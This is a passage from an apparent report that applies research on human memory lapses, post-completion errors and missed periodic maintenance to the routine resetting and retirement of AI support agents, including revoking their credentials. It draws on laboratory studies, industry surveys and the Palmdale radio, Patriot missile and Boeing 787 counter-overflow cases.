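Other studies find no effect of delay. In an earlier air traffic simulation by Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001), people forgot no more often after five minutes than after one. Nigro and Cicogna (2000) asked people to pass on a message and found no difference between delays of ten minutes, two days and two weeks. Wilson and colleagues think that monitoring is hard to sustain, which may explain both sets of results. If monitoring fades within a couple of minutes, delay would matter during those minutes and much less afterwards, when people depend on cues. In that case, the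 seven days between resets may matter less to the engineer than the minutes after nine o'clock, if she remembers the reset but decides to finish something else first. Einstein and colleagues found in 2003 that making people wait just five seconds before acting on a recalled intention caused a small but reliable increase in forgetting.

### Whether importance protects against forgetting

A manager might expect engineers to remember the reset if they understood how much it mattered. Rose, Doolen and O'Rear (2023), in *They Forgot Their "Baby"?!*, tested that expectation using students' phones, which students care about a great deal. They took the phones of 192 students who had come to the laboratory for other experiments, and clipped an activity tracker to each student's clothes. The tracker, unlike the phone, mattered only to the experimenters. When the session ended, the staff showed the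 students out and pretended to be busy while watching whether they remembered the phone and the tracker.

Twelve students, or 6%, reached the exit without their phones and had to be stopped. Thirty-four, or 18%, reached it still wearing the tracker. Rose and colleagues emphasise how small this gap is, at 10 to 13 percentage points depending on the group, but the relative difference is large, since students forgot the tracker nearly three times as often as the phone. Importance may not explain the whole difference, because students pick up their phones every time they leave a room, and some noticed an empty pocket.

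To test whether an instruction also helps, the experimenters told 84 of the students not to forget either object and gave the other 108 no such instruction. Four of the 84 and eight of the 108 had to be stopped from leaving without their phones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rose and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not reduce forgetting.

The researchers' own counts make the answer less definite. Another 21 students in the group without the instruction left the laboratory without their phones but remembered them before the exit, compared with four in the group that had it. In total, 27% of the group without the instruction and 10% of the group with it left the laboratory without their phones, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The instruction may have helped people remember sooner. However, the researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning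 students at random, and the groups' sessions differed in length, so something else could have caused the difference. The instruction made hardly any difference for the tracker on either count.

Students who said they had thought about their phones during the session forgot them about as often as the rest. Only 28% of students without the instruction, and 19% of those with it, reported such thoughts. Most of those who remembered their phones said the thought had simply popped into their heads.

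The diary study suggests that when importance helps people remember a task, it may do so by leading them to arrange a reminder, since caring about a task does not itself bring it to mind at the right time. Holbrook and Dismukes found that people remembered important intentions somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), had planned them in more detail, and were more likely to have set up a reminder. For 70% of the intentions they forgot, they had either assumed they would remember or made a mental note with no particular time or place. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from eight people who chose what to write down.

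The reset is more like the tracker than the phone, because it matters to the retailer and the engineer loses nothing of her own if she leaves without doing it.

### Believing that the step is already done

People can also skip a repeated task because they falsely remember doing it. They carry out practised actions largely automatically, and Dismukes explains that they therefore form little memory of each occasion. Later they may clearly remember doing the task in general but not reliably remember whether they did it today. If nothing around them shows whether the task is done, they have to guess from what usually happens.

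Einstein and colleagues produced this confusion in the laboratory in 1998. Participants worked through eleven three-minute tasks and had to press a key once during each, at any time after the first 30 seconds. As the tasks went on, they became more likely to press it more than once, apparently because they could no longer tell the current task from the earlier ones. Older people and people who were also doing something else made this mistake more often.

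People who are unsure whether they have already done something can either repeat it or leave it undone. *Loads and loads and loads*, a 2015 paper on the demands of remembering several things at once, describes experiments in which the same signals appeared repeatedly and participants had to press a different key if they had already responded to one. Older adults more often forgot responses they had made, while younger adults more often claimed to have responded to a signal they had missed. The second error is more dangerous for the upkeep of agents, because someone who wrongly believes they have already reset an agent has no reason to do it.

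Someone who is interrupted during a routine may also remember starting it and assume that she finished it. Reaching a later stage of a task can also seem to be evidence that the earlier steps were done. Nowinski and colleagues think that crews close to landing may have confused the current approach with the many earlier ones on which they already had their clearance by that point.

A reminder can prompt people to do a task, but it may not resolve their uncertainty about whether they have already done it. Vedhara and colleagues (2004) gave older patients a repeated key-pressing task. A sound, or a sound with a picture, greatly reduced how often the patients forgot to press the key, but not how often they pressed it twice.

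### The reset at nine on Monday

This research suggests that missing cues are the biggest threat to the retailer's reset. Nothing marks nine o'clock on Monday except the clock in the corner of the engineer's screen, which, like the pilot's, shows the right time without drawing her attention to it. The rest of the screen looks as it did at 8:55, and she associates what she sees there, such as new messages and payment alerts, with other jobs.

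The agent doesn't remind her either, since it keeps answering email whether or not its context is stale. If it started sending nonsense, that would remind her at once, so she will probably remember the reset most reliably when something is visibly wrong. This bias might do less harm than forgetting at random, because Xu and colleagues found that clearing the code environment hurt the sessions that were going best, and some sessions that look healthy are in fact going well. But errors that build up unseen, such as one order counted as two, wouldn't remind her to do the reset.

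Her Monday routine could help her remember the reset or make her forget it. If she always does it straight after the same meeting, the end of the meeting may come to prompt it, as one step in a cockpit prompts the next. When a public holiday moves the meeting to Tuesday, she loses that cue. Habit capture is most likely if she does the reset only when it is her turn on the rota, because her usual Monday, without a reset, is then the stronger habit.

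The agent's workload creates a further risk. She may remember at nine but see a batch of refunds in progress and decide to wait until it finishes. She is then in the same position as the crews who had to call the tower later, because the prompt has passed and the end of the batch may be no more noticeable than a point on the approach. If she then forgets, the omission is a lapse, even though she chose to wait.

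She may also have trouble telling past resets apart, since each involves the same few commands and a handoff note in the same format, and by September she may have done dozens. This should happen less with a weekly task than a daily one, because a weekly task is less automatic and the occasions are further apart. The risk would grow if the retailer moved to daily resets. If she were unsure, she could check when the current session started, but a person who falsely remembers doing the reset feels no doubt and doesn't check.

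The retailer could check some of these inferences against its own records. If missing cues are the main cause, missed resets should be more common in weeks when a holiday or a changed meeting disrupted Monday morning. If engineers mostly forget after deciding to wait, the log should often show a batch of refunds running at nine when a reset was missed. Neither pattern would prove what an engineer was thinking, but a year of records would cover about fifty Mondays.

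## Why retired agents keep their credentials

A missed Monday reset comes due again a week later, but the retailer retires its agent only once, so any step the engineer leaves out can stay undone for years. Revoking credentials is especially easy to leave out because the agent has already stopped by then and the job looks finished.

### Steps that come after the goal

A post-completion error occurs when someone reaches the main goal of a task and then forgets a final step. People take their copies and leave the original in the photocopier, or take a chocolate bar from a machine and leave their change. The forgotten step is usually cleanup that the machine requires but that isn't part of the person's goal.

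*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) explains these errors with Altmann and Trafton's model of memory. In this model, the activation of each intention fades with time, and people act on whichever intention is most active. A cue, such as the preceding step in a practised procedure, can reactivate an intention. People therefore remember a final step largely because they have just done the one before it. If something breaks that link, nothing else in the task reminds them of the final step. Someone using a photocopier, for example, already has the copies, and the next job is competing for their attention.

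Having a lot to remember makes the error more likely. In a 1997 experiment that Li and colleagues summarise, Byrne and Bovair had people play a computer game in which they switched on a tracker, destroyed an enemy ship and then had to switch the tracker off. Some players also had to recall letters during the game. Players who could hold a lot in mind and had no letters to recall left the tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players who could hold less in mind and had letters to recall. Byrne and Bovair concluded that people with too much to remember tend to forget the last step once the main goal is complete.

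People can forget a final step even when they know about it. In *Post-completion errors in problem solving*, Li, Blandford and colleagues gave students river-crossing puzzles to solve in their heads. Three of the six puzzles ended with an extra step, such as sending the empty boat back. All 36 students in the analysis had correctly identified this step in a practice puzzle, and 33 had rated it very important. They earned 50 pence for each correct solution, but still left the step out in 44 of 96 attempts.

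Reprimands and encouragement also do little. The puzzle study cites an experiment by Serig in which reprimands did not significantly reduce the error. Byrne and Davis later tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining in the tracker game, and none worked better than practice alone.

### Interruptions just before the last step

For their 2008 study, Li and colleagues built a simulated doughnut machine. Students set five compartments in a fixed order, started the machine, dismissed a report of how many doughnuts it had made and then pressed a button to clean it. After that they turned to a second computer for the next order. In some trials a packing task took over the screen for 75 seconds. The analysis covers 31 students, who each filled eleven orders.

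| Timing of the interruption | Cleaning step left out | Wrong step started earlier in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 0.6% |

An interruption just before the cleaning step more than tripled the omissions. An interruption earlier in the task made no measurable difference, presumably because dismissing the report still reminded the students to clean. Steps in the middle of the task were just as sensitive to an interruption immediately before them. The final step differed from them more in how often it went wrong without any interruption, but the comparison is loose because one column counts omissions and the other counts steps done out of order. The 8.6% is close to the 9.3% that Byrne and Bovair found in a version of their game without the letters.

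In a second experiment, with 34 other students, only a third of the orders required cleaning, which made the step less routine. Those orders began with a message that cleaning was required, and students had to click to dismiss it, so they had almost certainly seen it. They left the machine uncleaned about 27% of the time, compared with 16% across all trials in the first experiment.

Retiring an agent is rarer still. The retailer's engineer may do it only once or twice a year, so finishing one step will hardly remind her of the next. She might compensate by working more carefully or following written instructions, but the experiments tested neither. They used short games, and the doughnut machine's screen deliberately didn't show students how far they had got. The percentages therefore don't predict how often engineers leave keys valid. But the experiments do show that just after the agent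 has stopped is a bad time for the phone to ring.

### Features of steps that people omit

In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (2002), Reason used photocopying as his example. According to Albert's summary in the same journal, 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in the task. They rated leaving the last original in the machine as the most common, as Reason had predicted from the features of the step. The ranking is based on people's ratings rather than counts of originals left behind, so it is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' experiments. But it shows that someone can identify a step that is easy to forget by studying the task, before anyone records an error.

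Reason blamed a false completion signal for people leaving the original in the photocopier. When the copies come out, the job looks finished, and nothing in view reminds the person of the original under the lid.

*It's Not Just About Bricks and Mortar*, a study of omissions in construction and engineering by Love, Davis and colleagues, lists six features that make a step easy to omit. It credits four of them to Reason, the one about memory load to Norman, and the one about repeated steps to Herrmann and colleagues.

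- The step requires the person to keep a lot in mind.
- Nothing in the preceding step leads to it.
- It resembles a step the person has already done. When a goal needs two similar steps, people tend to leave out the second.
- The thing the person has to act on is out of sight.
- It comes near the end, when the person is already thinking about the next job.
- It departs from a familiar routine, which can take over.

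According to Reason, the effects add up when one step has several of these features, and the step then catches one person after another.

### Retiring the support agent

The retailer retires its agent on a Thursday. Five things have to happen, and the engineer starts with the one that customers would notice.

1. **Stop the trigger.** A rule in the mail system starts the agent whenever a customer writes. The engineer turns off the rule and ends the session, and within minutes she can see that no more automatic replies are going out. Her main risk is habit, because every Monday she ends a session and immediately starts another.
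2. **Revoke each key.** The agent has a token for the mailbox, a key for the order system and another for a courier's tracking service. Each has its own administration page. She has to remember which ones she has done and what else uses them, and the order-system key must wait until an accounts export finishes.
3. **Remove delegated access.** In the spring, the support manager let the agent read her calendar so that it could see who was on shift. That permission belongs to the manager's account and appears only in her settings. An engineer who has just revoked several keys may feel that she has already dealt with access.
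4. **Delete the memory files.** They are in a folder she opens every week, so she knows where to find them. But on Mondays she always keeps them.
5. **Update the register.** The retailer has a spreadsheet of its agents and the people responsible for them. She rarely opens it, and by now the agent it describes has stopped.

The table shows how these steps score on the six features. Every step after the first counts as near the end, because the agent has visibly stopped by then.

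| Step | Memory load | No prompt from the step before | Resembles an earlier step | Out of sight | Near the end | Departs from routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trigger | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| Revoke each key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 5 |
| Remove delegated access | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 4 |
| Delete the memory files | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | 3 |
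| Update the register | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | 3 |

Another engineer might score some of these steps differently, and Love and colleagues don't weight the features. But stopping the trigger would score lowest under almost any scoring, because it is what the engineer set out to do. It also makes the job seem finished when the later steps still remain. She is most likely to forget the steps that remove the agent's access.

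Revoking the keys before stopping the agent could help. Li and colleagues report that Byrne and Davis eliminated the tracker error by redesigning the game so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could complete the task. If the retailer revoked the keys first, every query would fail, and the error messages would remind the engineer to stop the agent. She would first have to let any refunds in progress finish, so that the agent did not stop halfway through a payment.

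This only works if nothing else uses the keys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 43% said their organizations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% said they let agents act under a human user's identity, and only 36% said they gave agents their own identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Revoking a shared credential can break other software, so an engineer has a good reason to put it off, but then has to remember to do it later, as the retailer's engineer does with the order-system key.

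### Idle agents in company systems

Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents, analyzed thousands of agents in customers' production systems over twelve weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

These agents can still be dangerous. About a quarter of the idle ones had a web address that let people outside the company start them without any check on who sent the request. An agent started this way has all the access its stored credentials allow. The analysis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configurations. That figure includes active agents and leaves out permanent keys stored elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many idle agents have permanent access.

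Some idle agents are not abandoned. Pogorelec notes that some run weekly, monthly or quarterly. A quarterly agent goes about 91 days between runs, so it would count as idle by the 60-day measure roughly a third of the time, but it would never reach 180 days unless it missed a run. The 44% is therefore the better estimate of abandonment, though it may still include agents for annual jobs or rare emergencies, and agents that someone is deliberately keeping in case the company needs them again.

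Abandoned agents accumulate, so even a correct count of them would not measure how often people forget to switch agents off. Suppose a company starts ten agents a month, uses each for three months and switches off six in ten when their work is done. After two years of retirements, it would have about 30 agents in use and 96 left over. About three-quarters of its enabled agents would be idle, even though it had switched off most of those it no longer needed.

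Arrakis also counted enabled agents. Switching an agent off is the step people are least likely to forget when they retire it, so most of these are probably agents that nobody has started to retire. Some may be partly retired, for example because someone removed the mail rule but left the agent enabled. The clearest post-completion error is a stopped agent whose keys still work, but the figures Pogorelec reports do not include a count of those.

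### Surveys of retirement and key rotation

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and only 21% said their organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents. In another of its surveys, which Digital IT News describes in *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*, 78% of organizations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

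The two results are consistent, but both concern formal procedures rather than what people do. A small company may reliably revoke its agents' keys without a written process, while engineers at a large one may skip the process they have. The retailer would count among the 21% if it wrote down the five steps above, even if its engineer forgot three.

The 418 respondents also gave some evidence that companies lose track of agents, and nobody can plan to retire an agent that isn't on any list. In the past year, 82% had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Even so, 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents they had. The alliance's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which overstates the result, because a company knows about an agent once it has discovered it.

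For *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 professionals how often their organizations rotated their agents' credentials, which means replacing them with new ones at intervals. A third of respondents were unsure, and 9% said rarely or never. Some of those who were unsure may work at companies that rotate credentials every week. Rotation doesn't necessarily end a retired agent's access. If software automatically delivers each new credential to the agent's configuration, an agent that nobody has removed will keep receiving working credentials, although old copies elsewhere will stop working.

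Companies that sell remedies paid for all three surveys. Token Security financed the survey of 418 and helped write its questionnaire, and Oasis Security commissioned the one on AI identities. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for software, sponsored the survey of 228, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This doesn't make the answers false, but sponsors have a reason to ask about things that companies lack. Arrakis has a similar interest, although its analysis used records of when agents last ran, which are harder to influence than survey answers. The main weakness of that analysis is its sample, because Arrakis's customers may differ from other companies and a few large customers could account for most of the agents.

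### Missing owners

Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, told Pogorelec that when a company stops using an agent, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". If he is right, most idle agents are like the retailer's after its rota ended in August, in that nobody forgot to retire them because nobody had intended to.

An engineer who is still responsible for an agent will sometimes see its name in a bill, an access review or a conversation, and any of these might remind her to retire it. An orphaned agent, which still has access but no longer has a responsible person, can appear in the same bill without anyone feeling that they should act. The longer an agent has been idle, the more of these reminders an owner would have had, so a missing owner is a better explanation for agents that have been idle for six months than for keys left over from last week. This argument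 is not conclusive, because an unused key may cost nothing and never appear on a bill.

The survey evidence is weaker than it first appears. The alliance's press release on the survey of 228, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, concludes that no single team owns agents' identity and access. But its figures show that different companies give the job to different teams, with security leading at 28% of organizations, development or engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and the identity team at 9%. If each respondent named one team, 77% named one of these four. Only some of the remaining 23% can be companies with no owner at all, which is far from Baron's "most companies". However, a company can make its security team responsible for agents in general and still have nobody who knows whether a particular agent is needed.

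In the construction study, Love and colleagues interviewed 59 managers, engineers and others at Australian construction, mining and oil and gas firms about why steps had not happened, and collected 85 omissions. They classed 51 of them, or 60%, as violations, such as skipping a design review to save time. Another 13 were lapses, in which someone forgot something they had intended to do, and 14 were slips, in which someone unwittingly left out or missed a step while working. Failures of memory and attention together made up about a third of the omissions.

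That suggests forgetting may be the smaller part of the problem for agents too, but the proportions might differ. Interviewees can describe a shortcut they chose more easily than a step they never noticed missing, and skipping a design review saves far more time than leaving a key valid. The study also had no separate category for steps that were nobody's job.

One of its cases shows why such a category would be hard to apply. Procurement staff could not order some offshore equipment until the engineering manager confirmed the specification. The manager never did, and the staff forgot to follow up, then assumed without checking that someone had placed the order. Love and colleagues describe this both as forgetting and as confusion about whose job it was.

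### Intentions lost in handovers

Cases like this one suggest, in reply to Baron, that a missing owner can be the result of forgetting. Suppose the retailer's engineer plans on Thursday to revoke the order-system key the following Monday, but on Friday she moves to another team. Her handover document lists the systems she looked after but not the key, because she thinks of the agent as already gone. Her successor takes over the service account without knowing about the plan. A year later an auditor finds a working key with no owner and attributes it to unclear responsibility. But the engineer still owned the key when she should have passed on the task, and she forgot to mention it.

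Mentioning the key might not have been enough. Reason remarks in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that he has found other people's requests easy to forget. The engineer's successor also has fewer cues than she did. She might remember the key when the accounts export finishes on Monday, because the export was her reason for postponing the revocation. Someone who only read about the key in a list would see the export as just another finished job.

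A manager can forget to reassign agents in much the same way. When the retailer merged two teams in August, the goal was to give everyone a new manager and new tasks. Finding someone to take over the old rota was a leftover step with several of the features on Love and colleagues' list. It came near the end, nothing in the merger prompted it, and the agent went on answering email as before.

However, this reply stretches the idea of forgetting. A manager who planned to reassign the rota but didn't had a lapse. If she never thought of the rota, she made what Reason calls a mistake in planning, and a reminder would not have helped because she had no intention to be reminded of. None of the surveys included questions about which of these had happened, or whether an agent lost its owner before or after its work ended.

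Unclear ownership probably explains more of the agents that Arrakis found than forgetting does, since most were still enabled and many had been idle for half a year. Forgetting better explains keys that remain active after someone has deliberately stopped the agent. That person was evidently responsible for the agent and had begun to retire it, so they much more likely forgot to revoke the keys or put it off.

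To find out which problem it has, the retailer could list every agent key that nobody has used for 60 days and record whether each key's agent is still enabled, when it last ran and who was responsible for it then. If the agent has stopped and the same engineer is still responsible for it, the retailer can ask her whether she forgot the key or kept it on purpose. If the responsible person left within a few weeks of the last run, the handover is the likely cause, and the retailer can check whether the handover document mentioned the key. If nobody was responsible when the agent last ran, the retailer needs to appoint someone before a reminder can help.

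## What maintenance records show about skipped periodic work

Some equipment fails unless someone restarts it every few hours, weeks or months. The best-documented cases of missed restarts involve an air traffic radio system, a missile battery and an airliner. None involves an AI agent, but restarting this equipment is much more like the retailer's Monday reset than any task psychologists have studied in a laboratory.

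### Three hours without radio at Palmdale

At about 4:30 on a Tuesday afternoon in September 2004, controllers at the Los Angeles Air Route Traffic Control Center in Palmdale lost radio contact with the aircraft they were guiding. The center handles high-altitude flights over about 178,000 square miles of Southern California, Arizona and Nevada. They could still see on radar that planes were getting close to each other, but they could not talk to the pilots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Errors Silenced Airports*, the controllers tried to reach other centers on their own cellphones.

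The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the center, had replaced the radio system's computers about a year earlier. It then discovered in Atlanta that the upgraded system would shut itself down if it ran too long. While the FAA prepared a software fix, it required technicians to reset the system every 30 days, a job it compared to rebooting a personal computer. By September 2004 only Seattle, one of 21 centers, had the fix, and the system at Palmdale had not been reset.

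A backup should have taken over, but someone had configured it incorrectly. In the first 15 minutes, five pairs of aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. A controllers' union official who reviewed the radar tapes said a cargo jet and a business jet passed within two miles horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The cargo pilot climbed about 1,000 feet after an alert from the plane's collision-avoidance system. The FAA maintained that lives were never at risk. The outage lasted more than three hours and led airlines and controllers to cancel, delay or divert about 800 flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*.

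### Counting to 49.7 days

An official of the technicians' union said that the system shut down after 49.7 days. That is how long a computer can count milliseconds in 32 binary digits before it runs out of numbers:

- 2³² = 4,294,967,296 milliseconds
- 4,294,967,296 ÷ 1,000 = about 4,294,967 seconds
- 4,294,967 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 49.71 days, or 49 days and 17 hours

Microsoft's *GetTickCount resets to zero after approximately 776 days* mentions a Windows counter that returns to zero after exactly this time. The new computers at Palmdale used Microsoft software, so such a counter is the likely cause, although neither the FAA nor the union named it that week. The union official said the software was designed to shut the system down to prevent a data overload, but his union's president denied this. Both could be partly right if a programmer had made the system stop when its counter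 ran out.

The same limit has since affected computers used in work on AI agents. Photon, a company building messaging for agents, kept several Macs running continuously and found that after about 49.7 days they could no longer open new network connections. The machines seemed healthy because existing connections looked normal and they still answered a simple test message. Photon's *We found a ticking time bomb in macOS TCP networking* traces the fault to a 32-bit counter. Apple has fixed it, according to *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime*, a notice from GreenMini, which rents out Macs. Ending an agent's session does not restart the computer it runs on, so if the retailer had used one of these Macs, its agent could still have lost the ability to open new connections in the eighth week, even if an engineer had ended the session every Monday.

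### Forgetting or poor training

The New York Sun's *Computer Glitch Leads to Havoc in the Skies* quotes a statement in which the FAA blamed the technician, saying that nobody had performed the required 30-day check and that following the agency's procedures would have prevented both failures. The technicians' union replied that the person assigned to the check had never been trained to do it, because the FAA had too few qualified specialists. In Professional Airways Systems Specialists' *Technicians’ Union Blames FAA and Known Software Problems for Air Traffic Delays*, the union's president compares the monthly reset to pumping air into a flat tire instead of repairing the hole.

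Both sides had an interest in how the failure was explained, because the FAA had put a system with a known fault into service and the union expected the FAA to discipline its member. But their accounts are compatible. The FAA established that the reset was not done, and the union offered a reason. Neither side said that the technician forgot. A technician without training might not have known that the reset was due, or might have done it wrongly and believed that it had worked. A reminder would have helped in the first case only if it had also explained what to do, and would not have helped in the second.

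The FAA sent a team to find out why the technician had missed the reset, so the accounts from that week came before any official finding. But if the 49.7-day figure is right, the reset was almost 20 days overdue when the radios failed. A badly timed phone call could explain why someone missed it on day 30, but not why no colleague or supervisor corrected it in the following weeks. Palmdale either had no check on whether the reset had happened or had one that didn't work.

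### A warning without a number

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery that should have intercepted the missile never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to the battery's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted the tenths of a second since it was switched on. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into a number with a decimal part, which its 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. The error grew in proportion to the running time. After an hour, it was 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the radar's search area by about 7 meters. After 20 hours, the shift was 137 meters, and a Scud would fall outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100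 hours, and its search area was off by 687 meters.

Turning the system off and on set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The system lost its target at a shift of 50%, so a simple calculation would have given a limit of 20 hours. The Army did not do it because officials assumed that crews would not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift and said that improved software was on the way, but did not say how long was too long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

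Nobody had given the crew a restart schedule, so they can't have forgotten a scheduled restart. The failure came at the first of the five stages of a remembered action, forming the intention. The warning described a hazard but included no action or time, so the crew had no specific task to remember.

Most companies with AI agents are closer to the Army's position than to the FAA's. The FAA knew roughly when its radios would fail, but the retailer knows only that its agent may work less well in a long session. An engineer would find "don't let sessions run too long" as hard to act on as the Army's message.

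### Room for one missed restart

The Boeing 787 airliner had a fault much like Palmdale's. A counter in the units that control its generators overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. If all four main units had been switched on at the same time, the airplane could lose all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and an FAA directive published in the Federal Register (2015) ordered airlines to turn off each airplane's power at least every 120 days. (The directive does not give the counter's units, but 2³¹ hundredths of a second is 248.6 days.)

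The interval determines whether the equipment keeps working after one missed reset. An airline that misses one power-off but does the next on time reaches day 240, eight days before the limit. If a Palmdale technician missed one reset, the next would not be due until day 60, more than ten days after the radios had failed.

| System | Restart due | Failure after | Restarts in a row that staff can miss |
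|---|---|---|---|
| Palmdale radios | Every 30 days | 49.7 days | None |
| Boeing 787 generator controls | Every 120 days | 248 days | One |
| Patriot battery | No interval given | About 20 hours | Not defined |

If the FAA had required a reset every 24 days instead of every 30, a single omission would have been harmless, because the next reset would have come on day 48. Each center would have had to do about three more resets a year. The same calculation applies to any task with a known limit, though more frequent resets can make an agent's work worse by clearing sessions that are going well.

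In 2018 the FAA replaced the periodic power-off with new software, which removed the chance that someone would miss one. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) lists one hour of work and $85 for each power-off, and five hours and $425 for installing the software. The installation therefore paid for itself in labor after five power-offs, or about 20 months, although some airplanes also needed up to 16 hours of other software work.

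After one periodic task was removed, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) again required airlines to turn the 787's power off and on at intervals, this time because the function that detects out-of-date flight data could stop working after 51 days. Later that year, the FAA described a report that three flight control modules might all reset at the same time after 22 days of continuous power. An airline following only the original 120-day schedule would have restarted its planes far too late to prevent either fault.

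### How many maintenance errors are omissions

These cases were serious enough for officials to write about. Collections of ordinary maintenance errors give a better idea of what share of errors are omissions.

In 1980, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen sorted 200 reports of human error at nuclear plants and classed 85 of them, or 42.5%, as omissions. In 68 of the 85, the missing act was "functionally isolated", meaning that the main task could succeed without it. Reopening a valve after a test is one example, and revoking a key after stopping an agent is similar. Reason cites a higher share from aviation, where omissions made up 56% of the 122 maintenance errors recorded at one airline over three years. Another 30% were incorrect installations, and 8% involved the wrong parts.

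*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) reports that the most common errors in a Boeing database were failing to install parts or installing them only partly. Among more than 1,000 maintenance incidents reported to NASA's voluntary safety scheme, the most common problem was omitting a required service procedure. In an Australian study, the most common errors included omissions, in the form of incomplete installations, but also the unsafe operation of systems such as wing flaps during maintenance.

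| Collection | Errors in the sample | Result for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen, nuclear plants | 200 | 42.5% |
| One airline, cited by Reason | 122 | 56% |
| NASA reports, cited by Hobbs | More than 1,000 incidents | Most common problem |

Omissions are probably the largest or nearly the largest class of maintenance error. The percentages are less informative about the retailer's reset, because many of the omissions were single steps within a job that someone had started, such as a cap left loose, whereas at Palmdale nobody completed the job at all. Like the airline accident figures, the percentages also measure shares of what went wrong, not how often people forget.

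The collections also don't establish that the technicians forgot, because, as Hobbs notes, a physical description of an error gives little insight into its cause. However, he lists memory failure among the most common errors in maintenance incidents and reports that technicians' memory lapses peak between three and four in the morning.

### Estimates from a nuclear handbook

Estimating how often the retailer's engineer will miss a Monday requires an error rate. The most widely used rates come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 to help engineers include human error in calculations of a plant's risk. It includes estimates of the chance that a worker will skip any one step of a written procedure.

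| How the worker uses the procedure | 10 steps or fewer | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each step correctly | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Has no boxes to tick, or uses them incorrectly | 0.3% | 1% |
| Does not use the procedure at all | 5% | 5% |

By these estimates, ticking off steps cuts omissions by about two-thirds, and using the procedure at all makes a much larger difference. But the handbook gives a 50% chance that people won't use a checklist as intended.

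Another entry, closer to the Monday reset, gives a 1% chance that staff fail to carry out a task scheduled weekly, monthly or less often, such as a test or maintenance job. At that rate, the retailer would miss one reset about every two years.

Few data existed on omissions in nuclear plants, so Swain and Guttmann based these figures on studies of other kinds of work and adjusted them using their own judgment. Because they could estimate only roughly, each step in their figures is mostly about three times the one before, as in 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. They also gave each figure a range. For the scheduled task, it runs from a fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate, or from one missed reset in about ten years to two or three every year.

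The estimates are also for a nuclear plant, with written schedules, trained staff and supervisors. The students in Li and colleagues' study skipped the doughnut machine's cleaning step far more often, but their task was designed to provoke that error. The retailer's rate of missed resets is probably between the two. Its rule is in writing, but an engineer there has many other jobs, and nobody checks whether she has done the reset.

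### Why skipped upkeep goes unnoticed

Some forgotten steps are discovered quickly because they cause an obvious problem. Hobbs quotes a technician who put a locking pin in an aircraft's nose gear as a precaution, was called away to help with another aircraft and forgot to remove it. The pilots could not retract the gear after takeoff and flew back to the gate, where staff found the pin. The technician learned of the error the same day.

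Skipping periodic upkeep produces no immediate sign, because the equipment works the same the next day. Palmdale's radios worked as well on day 31 as on day 29. The Patriot's aim did get worse by the hour, but the battery had no built-in recorder that could show it. Israeli commanders used external recorders and found the fault that way. American commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

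The harm can also come so late that nobody connects it with the work. Hobbs describes a Japan Airlines 747 that crashed in 1985, killing 520 people, because of a faulty repair to its rear bulkhead years before. The aircraft had made more than 12,000 flights and gone through six major maintenance checks since the repair. The error was not a missed step, but it stayed hidden in the same way.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a delay that causes no harm. A technician at Palmdale could have done the reset 19 days late without any consequence. After doing so several times, the technician might reasonably have concluded that the 30-day rule was overcautious, with no evidence to the contrary until the radios failed. If the retailer's engineer misses a Monday reset and sees no complaints that week, she may draw the same conclusion. She could be right, but a week without complaints is weak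 evidence either way, because customers may not notice a wrongly refused refund or may complain much later.

Upkeep also takes time from work whose results people can see. Restarting a Patriot left it unable to fire for a minute or more when a missile might arrive, and each software update took it out of service for at least one to two hours. During a review of later equipment failures in Southern California, local managers and technicians told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2006) that they were concerned about staffing and about dividing their time between maintaining old systems and installing new ones. A manager can show people a newly installed system more easily than a failure that a reset prevented.

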